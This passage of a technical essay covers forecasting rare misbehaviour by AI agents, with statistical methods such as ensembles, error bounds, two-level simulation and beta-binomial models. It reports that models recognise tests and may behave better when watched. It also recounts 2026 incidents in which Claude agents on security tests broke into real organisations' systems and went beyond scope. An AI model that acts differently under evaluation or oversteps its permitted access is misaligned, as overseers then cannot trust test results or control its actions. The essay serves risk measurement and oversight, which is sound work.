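Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used a simpler method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five networks, each on a random resample of the same data, to predict an average and a variance. To plan, they simulated 20 trajectories. In one version each trajectory used one network throughout, and in another it switched to a random network at every step.

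Using one model for a whole run keeps chance separate from ignorance about which model is right. Switching models at every step mixes the two, which can change a forecast considerably. Suppose two models are equally credible, and the risk of an unapproved purchase is zero per step under one and 2% under the other. Over 100 steps, keeping one model per run gives a risk of (0 + 86.7%)/2 ≈ 43%. Switching models at every step gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, because it treats the correct model as if it were chosen again at random each time.

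On a simulated running task, the method of Chua and colleagues needed an eighth as much data as one leading method that doesn't learn a model, and 1/125 as much as another. On three of four tasks, networks that represented both chance and ignorance did best, and a single network that represented neither did worst. How the trajectories switched between networks made little difference. These results show that separating chance from ignorance helps a controller, which mainly has to identify where its model is unreliable. A forecaster needs the estimated uncertainty to be the right size, which these results don't establish.

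### When models agree and are wrong

Models trained on the same data can agree about a situation that the data doesn't cover. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data may not help. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines the outcome in one region, but all the data comes from a second region, where the coin has no effect. More data from the second region leaves the forecaster at 50–50 on how the coin landed, but a single observation from the first would reveal it.

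For the booking agent, the hidden fact might be whether training left it with a habit of buying whenever a fare is corrupted. Even a million logs without a corrupted fare don't change the odds that it has this habit. If a small share η of the logs contains corrupted fares, the forecaster needs on the order of 1/η logs before the odds change much.

Several well-trained models would all put the chance of a purchase at 50% in this example. Their disagreement would be zero, so the formula would class all the uncertainty as chance, although all of it is ignorance. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by a factor of about 1,000 while the real uncertainty stayed the same. Young also shows that the disagreement between networks trained to fit their data exactly depends on the size of their random starting weights, an irrelevant setting that a programmer chooses.

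Ensembles can also rank their errors correctly but greatly underestimate them. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published set of five networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. At 100 steps ahead, the networks' disagreement and their actual error had a rank correlation of 0.90. If the disagreement had been the right size, about 68% of errors would have fallen within one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% did.

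Part of the cause was that the software fed the average of the five predictions back to all five networks at every step, which kept them from drifting far apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The networks also shared most of their structure, which limited how much they could disagree. The networks' estimate of chance was also unreliable because the training procedure favored predictions of zero variance. Rescaling the disagreement with real errors corrected the 68% range but not the 95% range, which matters more for rare events. Singh studied one robot with one gait, so other ensembles may be wrong by different amounts.

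Even the ranking can fail away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five models that predict the effects of actions on a simulated running animal. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, no better than chance. In two other families of models, disagreement remained informative, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a penalty for distance from the training data improved the ranking in the first family but made it slightly worse in the other two.

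A forecaster can therefore use disagreement to choose where to test next, but shouldn't use it as a margin of error without checking it against real outcomes. Low disagreement about a situation missing from the data is not evidence that the forecast is right.

### How small errors add up

A model that is nearly right at every step can still give a poor forecast for a long run. Total variation distance measures the error at one step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions give to any event. Let ε_π be this distance between the forecaster's version of the policy and the real one, averaged over the histories that arise in real runs, and let ε_E be the same for the environment's responses. If the starting conditions are right, then over *H* steps

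$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(\text{event}) - P_{\text{forecast}}(\text{event})\big| \le H\,(\varepsilon_\pi + \varepsilon_E)$$

To see why, we can imagine a real run and a simulated run side by side, with random numbers chosen to keep them identical for as long as possible. At each step, they separate with probability at most ε_π + ε_E. The event can happen in one run and not the other only if they have separated, and the chance of that over all *H* steps is at most *H*(ε_π + ε_E).

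With 100 steps, a policy error of 0.001 per step and an environment error of 0.002 per step, the bound is 100 × 0.003 = 0.3. If the forecast is 1%, the true probability could then be anywhere from 0 to 31%. The actual error can come close to the bound. For example, if the forecaster overlooks a purchase that has a 0.3% chance at every step, the true probability of that purchase over 100 steps is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%. Guaranteeing that a 100-step forecast is within half a percentage point of the true probability would require a combined error of at most 1 in 20,000 per step.

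Most errors matter much less, because they concern details such as whether the agent writes "Hello" or "Hi". If every error replaces one response with another whose risk differs by at most two percentage points, the bound shrinks to 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. The forecaster must then measure the probability of the purchase separately, since a purchase raises the risk to 100%.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a related bound for agents trained in a learned simulation. Their ε_m is the simulation's error on data from an old policy, and ε_π is the distance between the old policy and the new one. The agent's average total reward in the real environment falls short of its reward in the simulation by at most

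$$C = \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *r*_max is the largest reward per step, and the discount γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The change of policy appears separately because a new policy reaches situations that the old data didn't cover. A forecaster who uses logs from one version of an agent to predict the next version has the same problem.

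With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, a simulation error of 0.002 and a policy change of 0.001 give a bound of about 80, when the largest possible total is 100. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is too pessimistic. Taken literally, a version of it for shorter simulations implies that the simulation should not be used at all. They measured how fast the simulation's error grew as the policy changed, and it grew more slowly with more training data. They concluded that short simulated runs starting from real recorded states are worthwhile.

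The same solution works for forecasts. If a simulation covers only the five steps after a recorded time-out, the error bound is 5 × 0.003 = 1.5 percentage points, so a conditional rate of 5% becomes a range from 3.5% to 6.5%. Multiplying by an exposure rate of 2% from the logs gives a forecast between 0.07% and 0.13% for purchases after time-outs. Simulating all 100 steps would give a range too wide to use. The forecast from the short simulation still assumes that the new agent meets time-outs as often as the old one, and in similar circumstances.

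### Predicting an agent in a new environment

To use these bounds, the forecaster needs an estimate of the error in real use and may not have one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's behaviour in a known environment can tell us about its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the known environment, and that the agent always picks the decision with the best expected result. A real agent is less predictable than this, so their limits overstate how well a forecaster can predict it.

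Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure and hidden factors, such as a patient's general fitness, also affect the disease. The AI will then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of two levels. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match everything seen so far but lead to opposite choices for these patients. Data on patients who had that blood pressure naturally doesn't settle the question, because those patients may differ from the new ones in the hidden factors.

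Their first theorem states exactly when a forecaster can rule a decision out. If the result is either good or bad and the agent has no further information, the condition reduces to

$$P_d(z, \text{good}) + P_{d^*}(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

where *z* is the feature that the new environment fixes, *d*\* is the decision to rule out, and *d* is an alternative. The first term is the probability, in the known environment, that *z* occurs and *d* turns out well. The second is the probability that *z* occurs and *d*\* turns out badly. Neither can exceed the probability of *z*, so if the decision doesn't affect *z*, the condition can hold only if *z* was already present in more than half of the known cases. In the medical example it was present in 40%, so no record of results could have ruled out either treatment.

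This makes rare situations hard to forecast. Time-outs occur in only 2% of the booking agent's runs, so by this standard the forecaster can't use the logs to rule out any choice in an environment that forces a time-out in every run. The other theorems show that records from several environments narrow the possibilities, but that the forecaster can't rule out anything if the agent knows a feature has changed and nobody specifies how.

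The limits apply to a forecaster who knows nothing about causes and can't test the agent in the new environment. A forecaster who knows that time-outs affect the agent the same way, whatever caused them, can apply the old results to the new environment. If the forecaster can recreate the new environment, they can watch the agent there instead of inferring what it will do. The theorems matter most for environments that testers can't recreate, such as one where purchases spend real money.

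### Agents that recognise tests

An agent can detect differences between a test and real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete trajectories as coming from one or the other. It classified 98.9–100% of trajectories from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. In its written reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

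Those figures show what the model can detect when asked, not what it notices while working. The researchers also used a monitor to look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning during the tasks themselves:

| Type of conversation | Model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | Model's reasoning considers how it is overseen |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |

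When they replayed real conversations instead, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. These measure recognition, and recognising a test doesn't always change what an agent does. In the alignment tests, however, the monitor more often flagged such reasoning as having affected the model's decisions than it did in the replayed conversations.

If recognition does change behaviour, the error can be large. Suppose the booking agent buys without asking after 0.1% of time-outs when it recognises a test and after 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, the two rates are

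$$\text{tests: } 0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% \approx 0.15\%, \qquad \text{real use: } 0.05 \times 0.1\% + 0.95 \times 5\% \approx 4.8\%$$

The forecast of 0.15% is too low by a factor of 32. Running more tests narrows the interval around that forecast but doesn't bring it any closer to 4.8%.

A forecaster can also mistake this pattern for agent randomness. If the agent recognises half of the test scenarios, it buys after about 2.6% of time-outs overall and may seem to misbehave occasionally for no reason, even though its policy depends consistently on something in the environment. Testers can check for this by running pairs of tests that differ only in one suspected clue, such as a file name, and restarting each test many times. If the rates of misbehaviour differ by more than chance would explain, the clue belongs in the list of situations, with its own exposure rate and conditional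 rate.

This check works only for clues that testers think of. Sorting runs by whether the agent mentions a test is less reliable, because an agent may recognise a test without saying so. The opposite mistake is also possible, and a later section describes a case where agents acted on real systems during a test.

### Checking forecasts against real use

The most direct way to estimate a forecaster's error is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and, in retrospect, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They updated their method after GPT-5.4's release but before seeing its results. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

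This correlation mainly shows that replaying conversations can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. A harder test is to compare it with assuming that rates will not change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no more accurate on average. Many rates had barely changed, so the assumption was often nearly right. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

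The method was better at predicting the direction of a change. Across the model releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were right about whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Outsiders can make some of these predictions with public data. Using WildChat conversations, the researchers correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more often.

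Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations also let them split each error into two factors. Let *r*(old) be GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, *r*(new) its rate on replays of its own later conversations, and *r*(real) its rate in use. Then

$$\frac{r(\text{old})}{r(\text{real})} = \frac{r(\text{old})}{r(\text{new})} \times \frac{r(\text{new})}{r(\text{real})}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from the test environment. These errors can partly cancel. If using old conversations doubles the estimated rate and the test environment divides it by three, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. A small total error is therefore weak evidence that both parts are accurate.

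A record like this gives a more realistic margin of error than a binomial interval. For example, too little data can't easily explain the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Even two cases in 100,000 test responses would give an exact binomial upper limit of only 7.2 per 100,000, about a fifth of the real rate.

The record covers common behaviours in chat, so it provides little evidence about very rare ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if old conversations can trigger the new failure.

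### Agents' forecasts about themselves

Current evidence suggests that an agent's own estimates of how likely it is to fail are unreliable, though asking for them would take much less work than all this testing. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

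| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. The chance that a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one was between 51% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, perhaps because a plausible solution raises confidence even when it is wrong, but the differences could be due to chance.

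Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. Rescaling that model's original estimates to match its real success rate made them almost perfectly accurate on average. That is a weak result, because a forecaster who predicted 35% for every task would be just as accurate on average without distinguishing between tasks.

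An agent's confidence during a run can also reflect little more than how long the run has lasted. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for stating probabilities that matched how its runs ended. On simulated household tasks, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. It had therefore learned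 mostly about differences between tasks.

Consulting several models helps less than it might seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For *k* forecasters with equal error variance σ² and correlation *r*, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

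Averaging three independent forecasters would cut the variance by 67%, but with a correlation of 0.77 between them, the reduction is only 15%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. In the programming tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

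All these experiments concern success at a task. An agent would probably find it harder to forecast its own misbehaviour, because it would have far fewer examples to learn from, and a question such as "Would you buy a ticket without permission?" is easy to recognise as a test. A forecaster can still record the agent's answer alongside other features of a run, then count how often runs with each answer contain an unapproved purchase.

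## Combining the three sources into a forecast for many runs

An airline that plans 10,000 bookings needs a forecast for the whole batch. That forecast has to include chance in the agent, chance in the environment, and the forecaster's doubt about the rates of both. Suppose testers examine 1,000 sampled booking environments and find a faulty price feed in two of them. They then put the same fault into 20 test runs, and the agent buys without approval in six. If it never does so without the fault, the point forecast is

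$$\frac{2}{1{,}000} \times \frac{6}{20} = 0.0006$$

per run, or 6 unapproved purchases in 10,000 runs.

Very little data supports this number. The exact 95% binomial interval for the exposure rate runs from 0.024% to 0.72%, a factor of about 30, and the one for the conditional rate runs from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.6.

### Two loops of simulation

Risk engineers combine chance and ignorance with a two-level simulation. An outer loop draws one possible value for each unknown rate. An inner loop then simulates the runs with those values fixed, so that their outcomes differ only by chance. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes this procedure for nuclear reactors. Its software plots the results of all the outer draws as a "probability box", which shows how far the forecaster's ignorance could shift the distribution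 of outcomes.

The outer loop needs a distribution for each rate. For *k* events in *n* independent trials, a common choice is the beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½, which gives

$$e \sim \text{Beta}(2.5,\ 998.5), \qquad c \sim \text{Beta}(6.5,\ 14.5)$$

for the exposure rate *e* and the conditional rate *c*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also use beta distributions, partly because these can be very lopsided but never produce a probability below 0 or above 1.

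Three possible outer draws show how the loops work together:

| Exposure rate drawn | Conditional rate drawn | Expected purchases in 10,000 runs | Range of counts in the inner loop (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 40% | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.2% | 30% | 6 | 2 to 11 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10 | 4 to 17 |

The differences between rows come from ignorance, and the spread within a row comes from chance. A formula could replace the inner loop in this simple case, but with a real agent, the inner loop would run the agent itself or a Markov chain.

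Over many outer draws, the expected number of purchases has a median of 6.3 and a 95% range from 1.1 to 22. The forecaster should give a 26% probability that this expected number is above 10. This is Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency" format, which gives a degree of belief to each frequency in a range. The mean is 7.7, higher than the point forecast of 6 because of the half events added to each count.

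The EPA, the US environmental regulator, advises adding draws to a simulation until the percentiles that matter for the decision stop changing. In its example, 5,000 draws are enough to stabilize the median but not the 95th percentile.

Uncertainty about the rates also lowers the chance of seeing any purchases. With the rates fixed at 0.2% and 30%, the chance of at least one purchase in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9994¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%. Averaged over the rates drawn in the outer loop, it is 96%, because some of the plausible rates are very low. Drawing new rates for every run would wrongly give 99.96%, an error similar to switching between learned models at every step.

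For a single run, the forecast is the same with one loop or two. Jyrkama and Pandey show that the uncertainty in an overall failure probability depends only on the simulation's sampling error, not on whether the two kinds of uncertainty are separated. The booking agent's chance of an unapproved purchase in its next run is 0.077% either way. The separation matters for a batch because every run in it has the same unknown rates.

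Nuclear regulators rely mainly on the mean. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) usually compare the mean with the safety limit, and sometimes also consider the range, in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

Kaplan and Garrick go further by including the size of the damage. They plot how often damage of at least a given size occurs, drawing a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. An airline could use these curves to say, for example, with 90% confidence, that losses above $10,000 occur in no more than a certain share of batches. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal.

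They also answer the complaint that nobody can list every scenario by adding an "other" category and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. If the 1,000 sampled environments contained no unlisted kind of fault, the same half-event rule gives such faults an average exposure rate of about 0.05%. If the agent reacted to them as badly as to the known fault, they would add about 1.5 purchases to the mean of 7.7. The conditional rate is the weak point because nobody can test an agent on a fault nobody has thought of.

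### Why multiplying the ends gives too wide a range

Multiplying the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a wider range than the two-level simulation does. With the exact intervals, the range is 0.3 to 39 purchases, a factor of about 136, compared with about 21 for the simulation.

Part of the difference comes from using exact binomial intervals, which are conservative by design. The beta distributions have narrower 95% ranges, spanning factors of 15 and 3.8, but multiplying the ends of those ranges still gives 0.6 to 33, a factor of almost 60. The main reason for the difference is that multiplying the ends assumes both rates are extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that both rates exceed their upper limits is 0.025², or one in 1,600, whereas the forecaster wanted a limit with a one in 40 chance of being exceeded.

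Independent errors partly cancel. If *R*ₑ and *R*_c are the factors that the two ranges span, their product spans roughly

$$R \approx \exp\sqrt{(\ln R_e)^2 + (\ln R_c)^2}$$

which gives 21 for factors of 15 and 3.8. Simple multiplication would be right only if the errors always went in the same direction, for example because one faulty detector had inflated both counts.

The formula also shows that the next tests should measure exposure. If testers sampled ten times as many environments, for a total of 10,000, and the proportions stayed the same, the range for purchases would shrink from a factor of 21 to about 5. With ten times as many runs that contain the fault, for a total of 200, it would shrink only to about 16, and even learning the conditional rate exactly would leave a factor of 15. Measuring exposure would mean checking 9,000 more environments, compared with 180 more runs, but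 checking a price feed for faults doesn't require running the agent.

Other forecasts may have no single main source of uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measured how much four factors contributed to the uncertainty in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. All four contributed similar amounts, so better data on any one would have left most of the uncertainty in place.

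With a range this wide, extra digits also add no useful information. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data. For the booking agent, the band from 1 to 10 purchases per 10,000 runs has a probability of about 72%. They also warn that methods built for power stations assume parts with known failure rates, whereas an AI model doesn't divide into such parts and its behaviour can change with each update. The two-level simulation doesn't need separate parts because it measures the whole agent, but it doesn't account for changes caused by updates.

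### Faults that affect many runs together

So far, each run has had its own independent chance of meeting the fault. Suppose instead that the airline runs the agent at 20 sites, with 500 runs at each, and that a site's price feed is either faulty throughout or sound throughout. With the rates fixed at 0.2% and 30%, the expected number of purchases is

$$20 \times 0.002 \times 500 \times 0.3 = 6$$

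as before. But the chance that any site is faulty is 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4%, so about 96% of such batches contain no unapproved purchase. In the rest, a faulty site produces about 150.

The exposure rate determines whether any purchases happen. Because that rate is uncertain, the chance of at least one purchase could be anywhere from 0.8% to 12%. The conditional rate determines how many purchases to expect at a faulty site, which is between 68 and 259. An airline that could easily refund six tickets might therefore still want an automatic stop after the third purchase at one site.

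A simulation with only an outer loop can't show this difference, because it gives the same range of expected purchases, 1.1 to 22, whether faults affect single runs or whole sites. Murray and colleagues use only one loop, so their results describe uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage would vary from year to year. They leave out the two-level version to keep the method simple, but list it as a possible extension.

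The test data may not show whether faults affect single environments or whole sites. If testers took 1,000 environments from 1,000 different sites and found two faulty ones, either is possible. If they had instead taken 50 environments from each of 20 sites, a fault that affects a whole site would have appeared in all 50 of its environments, so finding only two faulty environments would rule that out. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the testers chose the environments, as well as how many were faulty.

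Most real faults fall between these extremes. The beta-binomial model covers the middle by giving each site its own purchase rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For *m* runs at one site, the chance of exactly *k* purchases is

$$P(K=k) = \binom{m}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\ m-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two runs at the same site is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The variance of the count is

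$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = m\mu(1-\mu)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Because ρ is multiplied by *m* − 1, even a small correlation has a large effect at a busy site. The table shows the effect for 20 sites with 500 runs each, all with an average of 6 purchases:

| How the risk varies between sites | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of at least one purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ = 0) | 2.4 | 99.8% |
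| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.01 | 6 | 88% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 17 | 36% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 30 | 15% |
| Each site wholly faulty or wholly sound | 30 | 4% |

The last two rows have the same mean, correlation and standard deviation, but their chances of a purchase differ by almost a factor of four. The beta-binomial model allows for sites with slightly raised risks, which often produce a purchase or two, whereas the other model treats each site as either wholly faulty, with a purchase rate of 30%, or sound, with a rate of zero. If the forecaster knows the mechanism, such as a price feed that serves a whole site, simulating it directly is better. The beta-binomial model is more useful when sites clearly differ and nobody knows why.

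Two faults are too few to estimate ρ, so a forecaster should report the chance of at least one purchase under several assumptions. A single number would not show that this chance could be 4% or 99.8%, depending on the assumption.

### Copies of one model and repeated decisions

Reliability engineers have long worried about failures with a common cause. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on separate lines, where either can do the job if the other fails. If they have the same design, manufacturer, workload and surroundings, they are more likely to fail together than their individual failure rates suggest.

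A standard way to model this is to assume that a share *g* of each part's failures comes from a cause that affects both parts. If each part fails with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is roughly

$$Q_{\text{both}} = gQ + \big[(1-g)Q\big]^2$$

Suppose the airline has a second copy of the model review each purchase. After a price-feed fault, each copy makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a bad purchase gets past both in 9% of cases. If half of the mistakes have a common cause, such as a corrupted fare that looks like a bargain to both copies, the rate rises to about 17% (0.15 + 0.15²). If all of the mistakes have a common cause, the rate is 30%, because the second copy catches no bad purchases.

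Copies with identical weights have the same conditional rate, but each samples its own tokens, so identical weights alone do not make them fail together. If that rate is 30% for every instance of the fault, a thousand copies that encounter it will make about 300 purchases. Copies fail together when they also share something that varies, such as a price feed, a sampling seed, an update, or details of a fault to which the model always reacts in the same way.

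Because each fault was tested only once, the six purchases in 20 tests might mean that about 30% of corrupted fares always trigger a purchase and the rest never do. In that case, if a fault at a site produces the same corrupted fare in all 500 runs, the chance of any purchase across the 20 sites drops from 4% to 1.2%, but a site with any purchases would have 500 instead of 150.

Copies of a model also share the forecaster's ignorance about them, which is easy to confuse with a common cause. Drouin and colleagues point out that when the same data inform the estimates for several parts, a simulation must use a single drawn value for all of them. For example, suppose the agent overpays only if two price feeds of the same make fail at once. Even if they fail independently, the forecaster knows both failure rates only from the same 2 in 1,000 environments. The chance of a double failure is then

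$$E(e^2) = E(e)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e)$$

or 8.7 in a million, which is 40% higher than the 6.2 in a million from multiplying the average rates. Drouin and colleagues stress that accounting for shared ignorance does not account for common causes, so a model may need both. Murray and colleagues face a similar problem because they take their rates from experts, whose errors may go in the same direction for every rate. They therefore draw all the values in one pass from the same expert.

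Decisions within one run are often linked even more closely than copies are, because each decision becomes part of the history for the next. Suppose the agent has five chances to buy after a fault, and testers have measured a 7% risk at each chance:

| Link between the five decisions | Chance of a purchase in the run |
|---|---|
| Independent | 30% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 20% |
| The agent decides once and keeps to it | 7% |

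An agent that writes "I must ask the customer first" after the fault may well follow that rule for the rest of the run. A forecaster who multiplied the five chances as if they were independent would then overstate the risk by a factor of four. The forecaster could also understate the risk if the agent becomes more willing to buy after each failed search, because a rate measured at its first decision would be too low for its fifth. A Markov chain that counts the failed searches can represent this change, but the beta-binomial model can't because it ignores the order of decisions.

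### Scoring the forecast afterwards

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the forecast probability for case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability.

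For rare events, however, a good forecast and a careless one get almost the same score. If 10,000 independent runs contain six purchases, a forecast of 0.06% per run scores 0.00059964. A forecast that purchases never happen scores 0.00060000, which is only 0.06% worse.

The logarithmic score penalizes such mistakes much more. It adds up −ln of the probability forecast for each actual outcome. The forecast of 0.06% scores a total of 50.5, and a forecast ten times lower scores 58.9, so the lower forecast made the observed results about 4,500 times less likely. A forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score as soon as one purchase happens. For a similar reason, Jones and colleagues report their forecast errors on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, since the ordinary scale mainly shows errors in large probabilities and the logarithmic scale shows errors in small ones.

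If a fault can affect a whole site, scoring each run separately is misleading, because one faulty site would count as 150 forecasting errors even though a single chance event caused them all. The forecaster should score the batch as one outcome, using the probability that the two-level simulation assigned to the observed number of purchases.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many forecasts, about 10% of the events given a 10% chance happen and about 95% of the 95% ranges contain the actual result. For the booking agent, this check applies to the range of counts, which includes chance from the inner loop. The range from 1.1 to 22 is unsuitable because it is for the expected number, which nobody observes.

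One batch can test some claims well, such as whether faults affect single runs or whole sites. At the fixed rates, the probability of no purchases in the 10,000 runs is 0.25% if faults affect single runs and 96% if they affect whole sites, so seeing none favours site-wide faults by a factor of almost 400. Including the uncertainty about the rates lowers the factor to about 24, because a batch with no purchases could also mean that the rates were lower than expected.

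The same clean batch provides almost no evidence about whether the 4% forecast was better than a forecast of zero. Even if no purchase happened, rejecting a 4% risk at the usual 95% level would take about 75 such batches. By then the airline would probably have changed the model. Murray and colleagues likewise find that there is too little data on real harm from AI to validate their risk models, although they argue that a number is still easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly".

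It is harder still to test whether a forecast divides the randomness correctly between agent and environment, because the number of purchases depends only on the product of the two rates. An exposure rate of 0.2% with a conditional rate of 30% gives six expected purchases, and so does 2% with 3%. A forecaster could be wrong about both rates by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, and still get an excellent score.

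Logs that record every fault make it possible to score each rate separately. The logarithmic score for a run with a purchase is the sum of a part for exposure and a part for the agent:

$$-\ln(ec) = -\ln e - \ln c$$

The exposure forecast can be scored on every run, but the conditional forecast only on runs with a fault. If faults affect single runs, 10,000 runs contain about 20 faults, which provide only as much evidence about the agent as the original 20 tests did. If faults affect whole sites, 96% of batches contain no faults, and those batches can't test the conditional rate unless someone deliberately creates one.

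## A case from 2026: Claude models outside their test environment

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems belonging to real organisations while taking security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents, which occurred across seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find a secret piece of information on a simulated network. Each agent's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

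The open connection was an environment fault, and what the agents did with it depended on their policies. In one incident, the boundary between agent and environment is less clear. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to end the run. The command for giving up didn't work because of a mistake in the software around the model, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. The failure to stop was the agent's if that software counts as part of the agent, but the environment's if the agent is the model alone.

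### Why 141,000 transcripts don't give a rate

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs the company had reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. The website btw.media warned that such a figure would be falsely precise, because the runs differ in model, benchmark, configuration and date.

The figure also uses the wrong denominator. The 141,006 runs are those in which an agent could have obtained internet access, but many may never have given the agent a reason to look for it. Anthropic later found that its first scan had missed some transcripts and widened the search to about 481 million, many of them unrelated to security. The total rose to four incidents across seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, although the agents were the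 same.

The missing denominator is the number of runs, for each model, in which the connection was open and the agent had a reason to use it, such as a target that had gone offline. With one incident, Mythos 5's estimated conditional rate would be 5% if it had 20 such runs and 0.05% if it had 2,000.

In a different test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. All 43 runs had an open connection, so 21% is a direct estimate of the rate given internet access. The exact binomial interval is 10% to 36%. The 21% estimate is thousands of times higher than one in 23,500, though the two figures come from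 different tasks and count somewhat different events.

### The conditional rate in a simulated replication

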